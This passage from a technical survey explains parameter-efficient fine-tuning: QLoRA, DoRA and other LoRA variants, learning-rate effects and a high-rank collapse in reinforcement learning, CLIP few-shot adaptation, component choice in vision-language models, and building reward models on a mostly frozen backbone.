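LoRA removes most of the memory needed for gradients and running averages, but the frozen weights still have to fit in GPU memory. In 2023, Dettmers and colleagues introduced QLoRA, which quantizes these weights, meaning it stores them with fewer bits. An 8-billion-weight backbone takes 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, but only about 4 gigabytes at the 4 bits QLoRA uses, plus a little for scale factors.

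QLoRA stores each weight in four bits, which can represent only 16 values. It divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale factor for each block, based on the block's largest weight. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 fixed fractions of that scale. For example, if the largest weight in a block is 0.05, a weight of 0.013 is 0.26 of the scale. The nearest fraction is about 0.246, so the weight becomes about 0.0123. The fractions are closer together near zero because most trained weights are small.

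To use a 4-bit weight matrix, QLoRA converts it back to 16 bits, multiplies by it and discards the copy. Gradients pass through these rounded weights to A and B, which stay at higher precision, so training can partly correct for the rounding. The conversions take time, and merging is more complicated than with ordinary LoRA because storing the merged matrix in 4 bits would round it again.

According to He, Ye and colleagues, quantization allows models with 32 billion weights to be fine-tuned on a consumer graphics card. This may let developers build a reward model on a larger backbone than they could otherwise afford.

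### DoRA

DoRA, or weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, separates the length of each column of a weight matrix from its direction. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, describe the method as applying the low-rank update only to the direction. With a trained vector m for the lengths, the new matrix is

W′ = m × (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

where the division and multiplication apply to each column separately, and ‖W + BA‖ holds the columns' lengths. The vector m starts at the lengths of the original columns, so the model again starts unchanged.

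Suppose a weight column is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the low-rank update adds another (3, 4), LoRA doubles the column to (6, 8). DoRA rescales the sum back to length 5, so the column stays at (3, 4) unless training also changes the learned magnitude m. An update that turns the column to (4, 3) has the same effect in both methods because the length is still 5.

DoRA adds only 4,096 trained numbers to the example matrix, but it has to compute the column lengths. In one comparison by Kazakov and Javat, training took 15.6 hours with DoRA and 12.4 hours with LoRA at the same rank.

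DoRA has outperformed LoRA in some experiments. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods on an image task with 14 training images, trying eight learning rates for each. DoRA's average score was higher than LoRA's at all four adapter sizes. The test set had only four images, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold for other subjects.

### Variants that change initialization, scaling, learning rates or rank

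Other variants keep the two thin matrices but change how training uses them:

- **Initialization:** PiSSA and MiLoRA start from parts of W instead of random numbers and zeros. Singular value decomposition splits W into simple pieces of decreasing size. PiSSA trains the largest pieces and MiLoRA the smallest, and both freeze the rest.
- **Scaling:** rsLoRA divides α by √r instead of r, which gives larger updates at high ranks.
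- **Learning rates:** LoRA+ uses a higher learning rate for B than for A. LoRA-FA goes further and freezes A at its random starting values.
- **Allocation of rank:** AdaLoRA removes the less important pieces during training, so some matrices end up with a higher rank than others.
- **Sharing:** VeRA uses the same frozen random matrices throughout the model and trains only vectors that rescale them.

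*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* included these variants in its tests of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. All the adapters with two thin matrices used rank 32, and all methods used the same learning rate.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| DoRA | 46.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 |
| AdaLoRA | 44.2 |
| LoRA+ | 43.9 |
| LoRA-FA | 43.0 |
| LoRA | 42.5 |
| rsLoRA | 42.3 |
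| VeRA | 40.7 |
| Model before training | 40.5 |
| MiLoRA | 18.0 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 |

A plain average of the paper's six test scores gives lower figures. The trained models keep the same order, but LoRA only equals the untrained model, at 36.6. The paper attributes PiSSA's failure to starting from the largest pieces of W, because reinforcement learning mostly changes other directions. An unsuitable learning rate could also have contributed.

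The rsLoRA results in *AQLoRA* (2026) show how a shared learning rate can make comparisons misleading. On a small language model, rsLoRA was the strongest method at ranks 4 and 8, with an average accuracy of about 75%. At rank 32, its accuracy fell to 37%, roughly chance level. The paper attributes the drop to rsLoRA's scaling, which made the update √32, or about 5.7, times larger than standard LoRA's. The loss on held-out data did not reveal the failure, since it was 0.108 at rank 32 and 0.103 at rank 16, where the model still worked.

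He, Ye and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 20 variants on 22 text and image tasks in more than 3,000 experiments. When well tuned, LoRA matched or beat most variants, and the learning rate mattered more than any other setting. Tuning ordinary LoRA is therefore more useful than switching to a variant, although DoRA may be worth trying.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) found that the weight changes from full fine-tuning had 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA settings. This was early evidence that LoRA might be too restrictive, but it doesn't prove on its own that LoRA will learn less, because much of a high-rank change may be unnecessary for the task.

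Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models using LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 and compared the results with full fine-tuning. For each condition, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the best. They trained for one pass on Tulu 3, a dataset of instructions and responses, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. They then measured how well the models predicted the text.

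In experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at smaller ranks. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly. The lab concluded that these adapters had run out of capacity for the amount of data.

In a fit across 14 models, the best learning rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Preliminary evidence suggested a ratio of about 15 for runs of around 100 steps or fewer. LoRA's B matrix starts at zero, so changes to the A matrix have little effect at first, and short runs benefit from larger steps. The best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

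LoRA also needed to cover the feed-forward matrices. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, and many later projects did the same. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than feed-forward-only LoRA at rank 128, although both had about 250 million trained weights. Applying LoRA to the attention matrices as well as the feed-forward ones brought no further benefit. One possible explanation is that the matrices with the most weights most influence how a model responds to a small amount of fine-tuning.

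On a subset of 10,000 reasoning examples, increasing the batch size (the number of examples used for each update) hurt LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning. Raising the rank didn't reduce this penalty, which suggests that it comes from training a product of two matrices rather than from a lack of capacity. Both methods performed best with small batches, so the penalty matters little to developers who can use small batches.

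In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the reward contains. When the reward only indicates whether an answer was right, each answer provides at most about one bit. The lab's run on the mathematics dataset MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 3 million weights.

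Other results partly support this. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the findings, trained a 3-billion-weight model for 500 steps with rank-1 LoRA. The training reward followed that of full fine-tuning, with LoRA using a learning rate ten times higher. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* reports that LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning from human feedback on LLaMA-7B. However, *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* found rank 1 too small for reasoning tasks, though its main comparison used the same learning rate for all methods.

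The tenfold ratio depends on how developers set LoRA up. Chen and colleagues analyzed how the best learning rate changes with rank and tested their predictions on language, image and reinforcement-learning tasks. With the usual random starting values for A and a fixed multiplier in place of α/r, the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank halves it. With a multiplier of 1/r, the best rate is nearly the same at every rank, but rates only slightly above it can make training diverge. If B starts random and A starts at zero, with a multiplier of 1, LoRA's best rate is close to that of full fine-tuning.

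### A collapse at high rank

In November 2026, Kazakov and Javat reported that raising LoRA's rank could make reinforcement learning fail altogether. They trained the base version of Qwen 3 8B on 5,399 hard mathematics problems using GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. Every run made one pass over the problems with the same learning rate and α = 32.

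| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% in the matching run. Scores for the methods that worked varied widely between runs. Full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so the small differences between ranks 1 and 64 may be chance. The fall from 73.1% to 4.7% is far too large to be chance.

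Larger batches didn't prevent the collapse. When Kazakov and Javat doubled the batch size from 64 to 128 answers, accuracy at rank 64 fell from 73.1% to 8.7%, and a repeat with a different random seed gave almost the same result. Because each run still made one pass over the data, doubling the batch also halved the number of updates. Accuracy at rank 8 also fell, but only to 64.0%, so the shorter training explains only part of the failure. Sampling more answers per problem didn't prevent the collapse at rank 256 either.

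At the largest batch size, the reward at ranks 64 and above stayed near the bottom throughout training, so these models never began to learn. The base model had to learn the required answer format from the reward alone, so the near-zero accuracy may be partly due to incorrectly formatted answers.

Kazakov and Javat also measured effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry most of an update. It was 13.8 at rank 64, where training succeeded, and 9.7 at rank 128 and 18.0 at rank 256, where it failed. Concentration in a few directions therefore can't explain the collapse by itself. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that effective rank consistently decreases during reinforcement learning, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed.

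DoRA stayed stable up to rank 64, where it scored 75.0%. Kazakov and Javat see this as evidence that separating length from direction helps, but they didn't test DoRA at rank 128, where LoRA collapsed.

### A gap under rubric rewards

In *Judging the Judges* (October 2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on tasks that have no single correct answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical questions, and a language model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should include. They applied LoRA with rank 32 to all the attention and feed-forward matrices.

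| Source of the reward | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, ignoring answers on which they strongly disagreed | 0.330 | 0.295 |

The scores are for 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The untrained model scored 0.266. With the two-judge reward, LoRA scored about 0.03 lower. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, the methods were level.

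Since LoRA scored the same with every reward, Liu and colleagues suspect that it lacked the capacity to use the better ones. That seems unlikely given how little data there was. The runs lasted 100 steps and used 6,400 answers. Even at 5 bits of information per rating, the ratings would total only 32,000 bits, while a rank-32 adapter for a model of this size has tens of millions of weights.

A low learning rate is a more plausible explanation. The study lists a rate of 0.000005 for both methods, but Thinking Machines Lab's results suggest that LoRA needs a rate 10 to 15 times higher than full fine-tuning does in such a short run. The length of the answers also suggests that the LoRA model was undertrained. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, full fine-tuning increased the average answer length from 1,610 characters to 3,869, while LoRA increased it only to 1,629.

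Liu and colleagues count LoRA's shorter answers as an advantage because judges often favor long ones. If LoRA simply learned less, however, the shorter answers don't show that it resists overoptimization. A fairer test would compare the two methods after each had gained the same amount of reward.

### Learning rates and the conflicting results

The learning rate could explain the whole gap under rubric rewards. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows that the effect can be large enough in supervised classification. It trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. With learning rates chosen in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, averaged over 15 runs each. Switching to the best rates found later raised validation accuracy by 3.4 points for LoRA and only 0.2 for full fine-tuning. Both of these rates were a quarter of the original ones, so they were still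 ten times apart.

The rank collapse is harder to explain this way because Kazakov and Javat divided α by r, which should keep the best learning rate roughly constant. They therefore avoided the scaling error behind the rsLoRA failure. But Chen and colleagues found that this scaling leaves little room to raise the learning rate above its best value, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the learning rate than supervised training. A rate that works at rank 64 might therefore fail at rank 128.

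Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, but they used different problems, chose the learning rate separately for each rank, and kept it constant during each run. When Kazakov and Javat tried a constant rate, training collapsed with other methods too, so they switched to one that fell gradually. They acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse. A search over learning rates at rank 128, with everything else unchanged, would show whether rank itself causes the collapse.

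Both conflicting results come from training models to generate answers. A reward model learns from fixed labels, which is closer to the supervised experiments, and its datasets are usually small enough that LoRA has ample capacity. Low ranks are a reasonable starting point, as long as developers adapt the feed-forward matrices and tune the learning rate.

Tuning is difficult when comparisons are scarce. With 500 held-out pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a 3-point difference between two learning rates could easily be chance. Held-out loss is usually more sensitive, but developers need to check both because loss can look normal when accuracy has collapsed, as the rsLoRA failure in *AQLoRA* shows.

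## Parameter-efficient tuning of vision-language models

Few-shot tests on images give some of the most direct evidence of how a mostly frozen model overfits. In a typical test, researchers train on 1 to 16 labelled images per class, across 11 standard datasets that range from general objects to pet breeds, textures and satellite photos. Most of these tests use CLIP, a model with matched image and text encoders trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Text generators that take images as input have more components that researchers can tune, and studies of them have mostly examined forgetting.

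### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP can classify images without any training on the classes. A developer writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares each prompt's vector with the image's. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. CLIP converts the similarities into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ is a small number that CLIP learned in pretraining. With only two classes, the class probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula with s/τ as the score, so few-shot classification is closely related to reward modelling.

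Suppose the image shows a husky, its label is "dog", and τ is 0.01.

| Prompt | Similarity | Probability | Gradient for the similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.25 | 26.8% | −73.2 |
| a photo of a wolf | 0.26 | 73.0% | +73.0 |
| a photo of a cat | 0.20 | 0.2% | +0.2 |

CLIP wrongly chooses "wolf". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, about 1.3 here. Its gradient is (probability − 1)/τ for the correct class and probability/τ for each of the others. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the similarity with "dog", lowers the one with "wolf" by about as much, and barely changes the one with "cat". If one step moves the first two similarities to 0.257 and 0.254, the probability of "dog" rises to 57% and the loss falls to 0.56.

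The effect of this step on the model depends on where the trained weights are. If they are vectors that replace the words "a photo of a", the gradient passes back through the frozen text encoder to those vectors. Every class shares them, so the step also moves the class vector for "fox", even if the training data has no foxes. The loss has no term that keeps the fox vector close to images of foxes. Training a small network after the image encoder instead would move the vector of every image but none of the class vectors.

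### CoOp and unseen classes

Small changes in a prompt's wording can have a large effect on accuracy. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points on one dataset of general objects. The paper's method, CoOp (context optimization), replaces the wording with a soft prompt, which consists of a few trained vectors of 512 numbers each, placed before the class name. Both encoders stay frozen. With 16 training images per class, CoOp was on average about 15 points more accurate than handwritten prompts, and more than 45 points more accurate on satellite photos.

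Those tests used the same classes for training and testing. A follow-up paper, *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022), split each dataset's classes in half, trained on 16 images per class from one half, and tested on each half separately. The table shows averages over the 11 datasets, including results for CoCoOp, the successor the paper introduces.

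| Prompts | Trained numbers | Seen classes (%) | Unseen classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 0 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| CoOp, 4 vectors | 2,048 | 82.7 | 63.2 |
| CoCoOp | 34,816 | 80.5 | 71.7 |

Compared with handwritten prompts, CoOp gained 13 points on seen classes and lost 11 on unseen ones. It did worse on the unseen classes of every dataset, with losses ranging from 0.3 points on ImageNet, where training covered 500 classes, to 21.5 on a dataset of human actions. Training 2,048 numbers is therefore enough to overfit. The comparison slightly favors the handwritten prompts because their wording had been tuned on all the classes. When the model had to choose among seen and unseen classes together, CoOp scored 65.6% and the handwritten prompts 65.2%, so training brought almost no overall benefit.

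The prompts overfitted to particular classes rather than to a style of image. Zhou and colleagues also trained prompts on ImageNet and tested them on four altered versions of it, including one made of sketches. CoOp beat handwritten prompts on these versions by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The same training can therefore raise or lower out-of-distribution accuracy, depending on how the new data differ from the training data.

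CoCoOp adds a small bottleneck network that turns the image's vector into a 512-number vector. The method adds this vector to each of the four prompt vectors, so each image gets its own prompts. This recovered 8.5 of the 11 lost points but slowed training, because the text encoder has to process all the class prompts again for every image.

CoCoOp's advantage did not come from having more trained parameters. On ImageNet, CoOp with 60 vectors (30,720 parameters) reached 65.3% on unseen classes, compared with 67.9% for CoOp with 4 vectors and 70.4% for CoCoOp. Zhou and colleagues argue that CoCoOp does better because fitting the prompt to each image shifts the focus away from particular classes. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) casts doubt on this explanation, because accuracy improved on both seen and unseen classes when CoCoOp's network was given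 fixed random noise instead of the image. The network evidently helps, but the image does not seem to be the reason.

### Trained tokens in the image encoder

Many image encoders are transformers that cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022) adds trained vectors to these tokens and keeps the encoder frozen. The shallow version adds vectors only at the first layer, like a soft prompt, while the deep version adds a separate set at every layer. Both versions train less than 1% of the weights, according to *Revisiting the Power of Prompt for Visual Tuning* (2024). *Visual Prompt Tuning* reports that they often beat full fine-tuning.

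Deep visual prompt tuning works less well in models like CLIP. *Progressive Visual Prompt Learning with Contrastive Feature Re-formation* (2023) found it hard to train and sensitive to its settings. The paper suggests that random vectors at every layer disturb the output, which makes forgetting and overfitting more likely. Prefix tuning has a similar problem in language models.

### CLIP-Adapter and Tip-Adapter

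CLIP-Adapter, a method from Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, puts a bottleneck network after the image encoder. The network takes the image's vector f, reduces it from 1,024 numbers to 256 and expands it again. The method then blends the result A(f) with the original vector:

new image vector = αA(f) + (1 − α)f

At α = 0 the model is the original CLIP, and at α = 1 it relies entirely on the trained network. On a texture dataset, accuracy rose from 40.7% at α = 0 to 66.1% at α = 0.6, then fell to 63.8% at α = 1. On ImageNet, accuracy peaked at 61.3% at α = 0.2 and fell to 59.1% at α = 1, below the original CLIP's 60.5%. Blending therefore reduced overfitting without changing the number of trained weights.

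The width of the network also mattered. On ImageNet, the widest network (1,024) scored 59.8% and the narrowest (32) scored 59.5%, both worse than with no training.

Gao and colleagues tried several values of α on each dataset and reported the best result, which may explain why CLIP-Adapter beat CoOp on all 11 datasets. *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ben Ayed, 2024) compared the two methods using a different image encoder and found that CoOp did better, averaging 80.0% to CLIP-Adapter's 75.5% with 16 images per class.

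Tip-Adapter requires no training. It stores the vectors of the labelled images, compares a new image with each of them, and adds the labels of the most similar ones, weighted by similarity, to CLIP's prediction. *Tip-Adapter* (2022) reports accuracy comparable to that of CoOp and CLIP-Adapter. A trained version, Tip-Adapter-F, also adjusts the stored vectors. With 16 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 512 numbers per image, it trains 8.2 million parameters, and this count grows with the number of labelled images.

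Tip-Adapter-F also depends on settings that developers normally tune for each dataset using extra labelled images. With this tuning and one training image per class, it averaged 70.9% in Zanella and Ben Ayed's tests. In *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) used the same settings on every dataset, and it averaged 64.2%, almost the same as the 64.1% of CLIP without further training. Methods that need this much tuning are hard to use when labels are scarce.

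### LoRA in CLIP's encoders

Zanella and Ben Ayed applied LoRA at rank 2 to the query, key and value matrices in every layer of both of CLIP's encoders. In the CLIP model they used most, each encoder has 12 layers, with a width of 768 in the image encoder and 512 in the text encoder, so LoRA trains 184,320 weights. They used the same settings for all 11 datasets, on which the original CLIP averaged 65.1%.

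| Average accuracy (%) | 1 image per class | 4 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Adapter | 65.7 | 67.7 | 75.5 |
| CoOp, 16 vectors | 67.6 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| CoCoOp | 68.8 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 70.9 | 75.6 | 80.7 |
| LoRA | 72.5 | 77.4 | 83.0 |

LoRA had the highest average at all three sizes, despite training 90 times as many parameters as CoOp with four vectors. It was also faster, taking 50 minutes to train on 16 images per ImageNet class, compared with 2 hours for CoOp. *SD-LoRA* (2026), which adds a form of distillation, raised the average for 16 images to 85.0%.

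LoRA sometimes lowered CLIP's score even on familiar classes. On photos of food, the original CLIP scored 86.1%, while the versions tuned with LoRA scored between 82.7% and 84.3%. Zanella and Ben Ayed suspect that the method lacked regularization, a penalty or constraint that discourages overfitting.

They also tested which parts to adapt on three datasets, using four images per class. Adapting both encoders worked best on average, although adapting only the image encoder was slightly more stable on satellite photos. Among the attention matrices, the value and output matrices worked best. Adapting more matrices at a high rank lowered accuracy on ImageNet and on a dataset of car models. The tests did not include the feed-forward matrices. Thinking Machines Lab advises adapting those too, but its advice comes from language models with far more training data.

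### What later methods recovered

*GLAD* (2025) points out that this evaluation left largely unexplored how well LoRA generalizes. Mrabah and colleagues have since compared methods on seen and unseen classes, again using 16 images per class and averaging over 11 datasets.

| Method | Seen classes (%) | Unseen classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 87.1 | 35.0 |
| ProGrad | 83.2 | 43.9 |
| CoOp | 85.2 | 69.0 |
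| KgCoOp | 79.6 | 72.8 |
| Layer normalization only | 79.3 | 74.8 |
| Sparse sign updates | 88.1 | 75.3 |

KgCoOp and ProGrad both try to keep trained prompts close to what handwritten ones already achieve, KgCoOp by pulling the prompts towards handwritten ones and ProGrad by restricting the direction of the gradient. *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023), which introduced KgCoOp, found that ProGrad seriously overfitted the seen classes. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) offers a reason such constraints can help, namely that training on class labels alone may push the text vectors away from the richer meanings that CLIP learned from captions.

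Other methods have improved on these prompts. MaPLe trains linked tokens in both encoders, and PromptSRC regularizes the prompts during training. *AttriPrompt* (2025), which builds prompts from visual details of the image, improved accuracy on unseen classes by 2.5 points over MaPLe and 1.5 over PromptSRC.

LoRA's 35.0% on unseen classes is probably not typical. *MMLoP* (2026) lists LoRA at 85.3% on seen classes and 70.6% on unseen ones. The two papers divide the classes differently, but that can't fully explain the gap, because CoOp's accuracy on unseen classes is higher in Mrabah and colleagues' table (69.0%) than in *MMLoP* (63.2%).

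Long training may explain much of the gap. Mrabah and colleagues used the settings of each method's official implementation. Zanella and Ben Ayed train LoRA for 500 steps times the number of images per class, so 16 images per class means 8,000 steps regardless of the number of classes. Half of the satellite dataset's 10 classes, at 16 images each, provide only 80 training images. With 32 images per step, training would repeat each image about 3,200 times.

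A separate experiment by Mrabah and colleagues supports this explanation. After 300 passes over the data, LoRA's accuracy was on average 8.0 points below its peak, while their own method, sparse sign updates, lost only 1.9 points. At each step, this method selects the roughly 0.1% of CLIP's weights with the largest gradients and moves each up or down by the same small amount. The selected weights change from step to step, so a whole run can alter much more than 0.1% of the weights.

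They chose equal steps because gradients from very few images are unreliable. When they compared gradients from one satellite photo per class with gradients from 16, the sizes often differed by orders of magnitude. The signs agreed for 58% of all weights and 71% of the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients.

### Full fine-tuning with a different optimizer

In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) attribute the overfitting seen in full fine-tuning on a few images per class to the optimizer. Researchers have often assumed that full fine-tuning must overfit with so few images. Gao and colleagues, for example, wrote that it would fail because CLIP has too many weights for so few examples.

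Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. With few images, the average squared gradient was much too small, so Adam's steps were too large. On three datasets, its first step was 82 to 213 times larger than that of plain gradient descent. Lowering Adam's learning rate so that its first step was the same size as plain gradient descent's raised its average accuracy on six datasets from 14.5% to 76.0%. Plain gradient descent reached 74.9%.

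With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning beat LoRA, CoOp and other parameter-efficient methods at every number of images per class, on all three versions of CLIP tested. This is strong evidence that training many weights does not by itself cause a collapse. However, plain gradient descent also kept the model close to the original CLIP, and limiting how far the weights move may protect against overfitting much as limiting how many of them move does. The results cover classes that appeared in training, so they do not show how well this approach would preserve accuracy on unseen ones.

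### Text generators that read images

In a vision-language model that generates text, developers can train the vision encoder, the language model or the projector, which is the small network that connects them. They often start with the projector. *DeepSeek-VL* (2024) describes training the projector while the vision encoder and language model are frozen, an approach adopted from InstructBLIP and LLaVA, an earlier family of open models. DeepSeek-VL's developers then trained the language model too, because the projector had too little capacity to learn everything from the data.

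*VL-Adapter* (2021) was an early parameter-efficient approach to tuning vision-language models. It inserts bottleneck adapters into the language model and trains them together with the layer-normalization weights and the projection from the vision encoder. LoRA tuning of LLaVA models is often similar, training LoRA matrices in the language model along with the projector. *The Projector Forgets Too* (2026) used this method to train LLaVA-1.5-7B and a similar model on one task after another. It then restored either the projector or the LoRA matrices from an earlier task and found that both contributed to forgetting.

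The most detailed comparison of components is in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* by Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025). They trained LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has 7 billion weights, on five tasks in turn: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in images and reading clocks. After the last task, they tested the model on all five and on eight general benchmarks it had not been trained on.

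| Trained part | Weights trained | Five trained tasks | Eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.9 | 76.4 |
| Projector | 20 million | 46.0 | 75.9 |
| Vision encoder | 400 million | 45.3 | 71.0 |
| LoRA on the feed-forward matrices | 500 million | 60.8 | 72.2 |
| Attention matrices | 820 million | 66.6 | 76.5 |
| Two of the three feed-forward matrices per layer | 3.8 billion | 73.4 | 76.2 |
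| All feed-forward matrices | 5.7 billion | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Language model | 6.5 billion | 68.8 | 66.9 |
| Everything | 6.9 billion | 64.1 | 65.5 |

The number of trained weights predicted forgetting poorly. Training 3.8 billion weights in the feed-forward part lowered the score on the other benchmarks by only 0.2 points, while training 500 million with LoRA lowered it by 4.2. The best results came from training the two matrices that widen the hidden state and freezing the one that narrows it. The study's main learning rate, 0.000005, is very low for LoRA and may have put it at a disadvantage.

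Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the forgetting to a bias in the output. After learning to count, the model captioned images with sentences such as "There are 2 photos in the photo." The more likely it was to produce number words in captions, the lower its score on the general benchmarks (a rank correlation of −0.84). When every component was trained, that score fell from 76.5 to 62.7 after the counting task, then recovered to 73.9 after the medical questions, which have more varied answers, so much of the ability that seemed lost was still in the model. The matrix that narrows the hidden state writes directly to the output, which would explain why freezing it helps. A reward model that gives a score instead of text would not show this bias.

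The same pattern mostly held in two other models. Training every component of Qwen2.5-VL lowered its scores on the general benchmarks by 17.5 points, while training only the attention matrices raised them by 0.6. Forgetting was worse in LLaVA-NeXT in all cases, with scores falling by 32.0 points when every component was trained and by 7.7 when only the attention matrices were.

Training the vision encoder helped with some tasks. When Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision only on clock reading, training all the components improved accuracy by 79.8 points, compared with 72.6 for training just the language model. For identifying birds, training all the components brought no extra benefit. If a task requires changes to the vision encoder, selecting which weights to train can limit the damage to the model's existing abilities. *Model-Dowser* (2026) estimates how important each weight is to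 those abilities and trains only a selected 10%. On an image-captioning dataset with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a combined score for the new task and earlier abilities was 79.9 with this method and 13.3 with full fine-tuning.

These experiments used nearly 108,000 training examples, far more than the few-shot tests on CLIP, so they are better evidence about forgetting than about overfitting on a few hundred labels. For a text generator with little training data, tuning the attention matrices is a cautious way to start. The vision encoder can stay frozen unless the task depends on visual details that the model misses.

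## Building a reward model from a mostly frozen model

With LoRA, a developer can turn a text generator into a reward model by training a small output layer and a few million additional weights. The training procedure is nearly the same as for full fine-tuning, and the two methods reach similar accuracy on large preference datasets.

### The backbone and the reward head

Developers usually choose a backbone that already follows instructions, since it has met prompts and answers in the same format. The team behind *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for example, started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The reward head that replaces the text output is usually a small linear layer, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025):

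score = w · h

Here h is a hidden state from the backbone's top layer, and w is a trained vector of the same length. In Llama 3 8B, w replaces a layer with about 525 million weights.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this design. The values of w started out random, and the labels came from people who picked the best of four answers. The scores were also shifted and rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to keep their scale consistent for reinforcement learning.

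Some reward models have no separate scoring head. *L3Ms* (2024) keeps the text output and uses the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as its score, which avoids training a new head from random weights. Generative reward models write a critique of the answer and then a score.

### Which hidden state the head reads

In a text generator, only the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole answer, because tokens can't attend to later ones. The standard recipe therefore adds an end-of-text token and computes the score from that token's hidden state. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that this recipe discards the outputs at all other positions, in both training and use. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls the last token's hidden state a "preference representation", because after training it holds what the model uses to judge the answer.

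The head can also take a combination of hidden states as input, such as their average, as in *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023). With a text generator, the average includes the hidden states of early tokens, which contain no information about the rest of the answer. This matters less in bidirectional models, where every token can attend to the whole text.

### Training the head and LoRA together

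The developer attaches LoRA matrices to the backbone and trains them along with the head, using the Bradley-Terry loss. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this method and trains the head in full. Using LoRA for the head would not reduce the number of trained weights, because the head is so small. In Llama 3 8B it is a 1 × 4,096 matrix, and its LoRA matrices would have 4,097 weights even at rank 1.

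The gradients show how the head and the backbone affect each other. Let A be the preferred answer and p the probability that the model gives to the label. Then

gradient for w = −(1 − p)(h_A − h_B)

gradient for h_A = −(1 − p)w

gradient for h_B = (1 − p)w

The head learns from the difference between the two hidden states, so anything they share, such as information about the prompt, cancels out. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently have little influence. For the same hidden states, the head's gradient at p = 0.99 is one fiftieth of its value at p = 0.5.

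Training pushes h_A in the direction of w and h_B in the opposite direction. If w starts with random numbers, this direction is arbitrary at first, which helps explain how a new head can distort the backbone's features. LoRA doesn't remove the problem, because its matrices also change the hidden states. If w starts at zero, the first step changes only the head. By the time the hidden states begin to change, w already reflects some of the comparisons.

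After training, the developer can merge the LoRA matrices into the backbone. In *PERL*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) did this before starting reinforcement learning. To score an answer, the system runs the prompt and the answer through the merged model once and applies the head to the last hidden state.

### From a head alone to full fine-tuning

Developers can train much less than this, or much more. The following counts are for Llama 3 8B.

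| What developers train | Weights |
|---|---|
| Linear head only | 4,096 |
| Small network in place of the linear head | 1.1 million |
| Head and LoRA at rank 8 on all matrices | 21 million |
| Head and top layer | 218 million |
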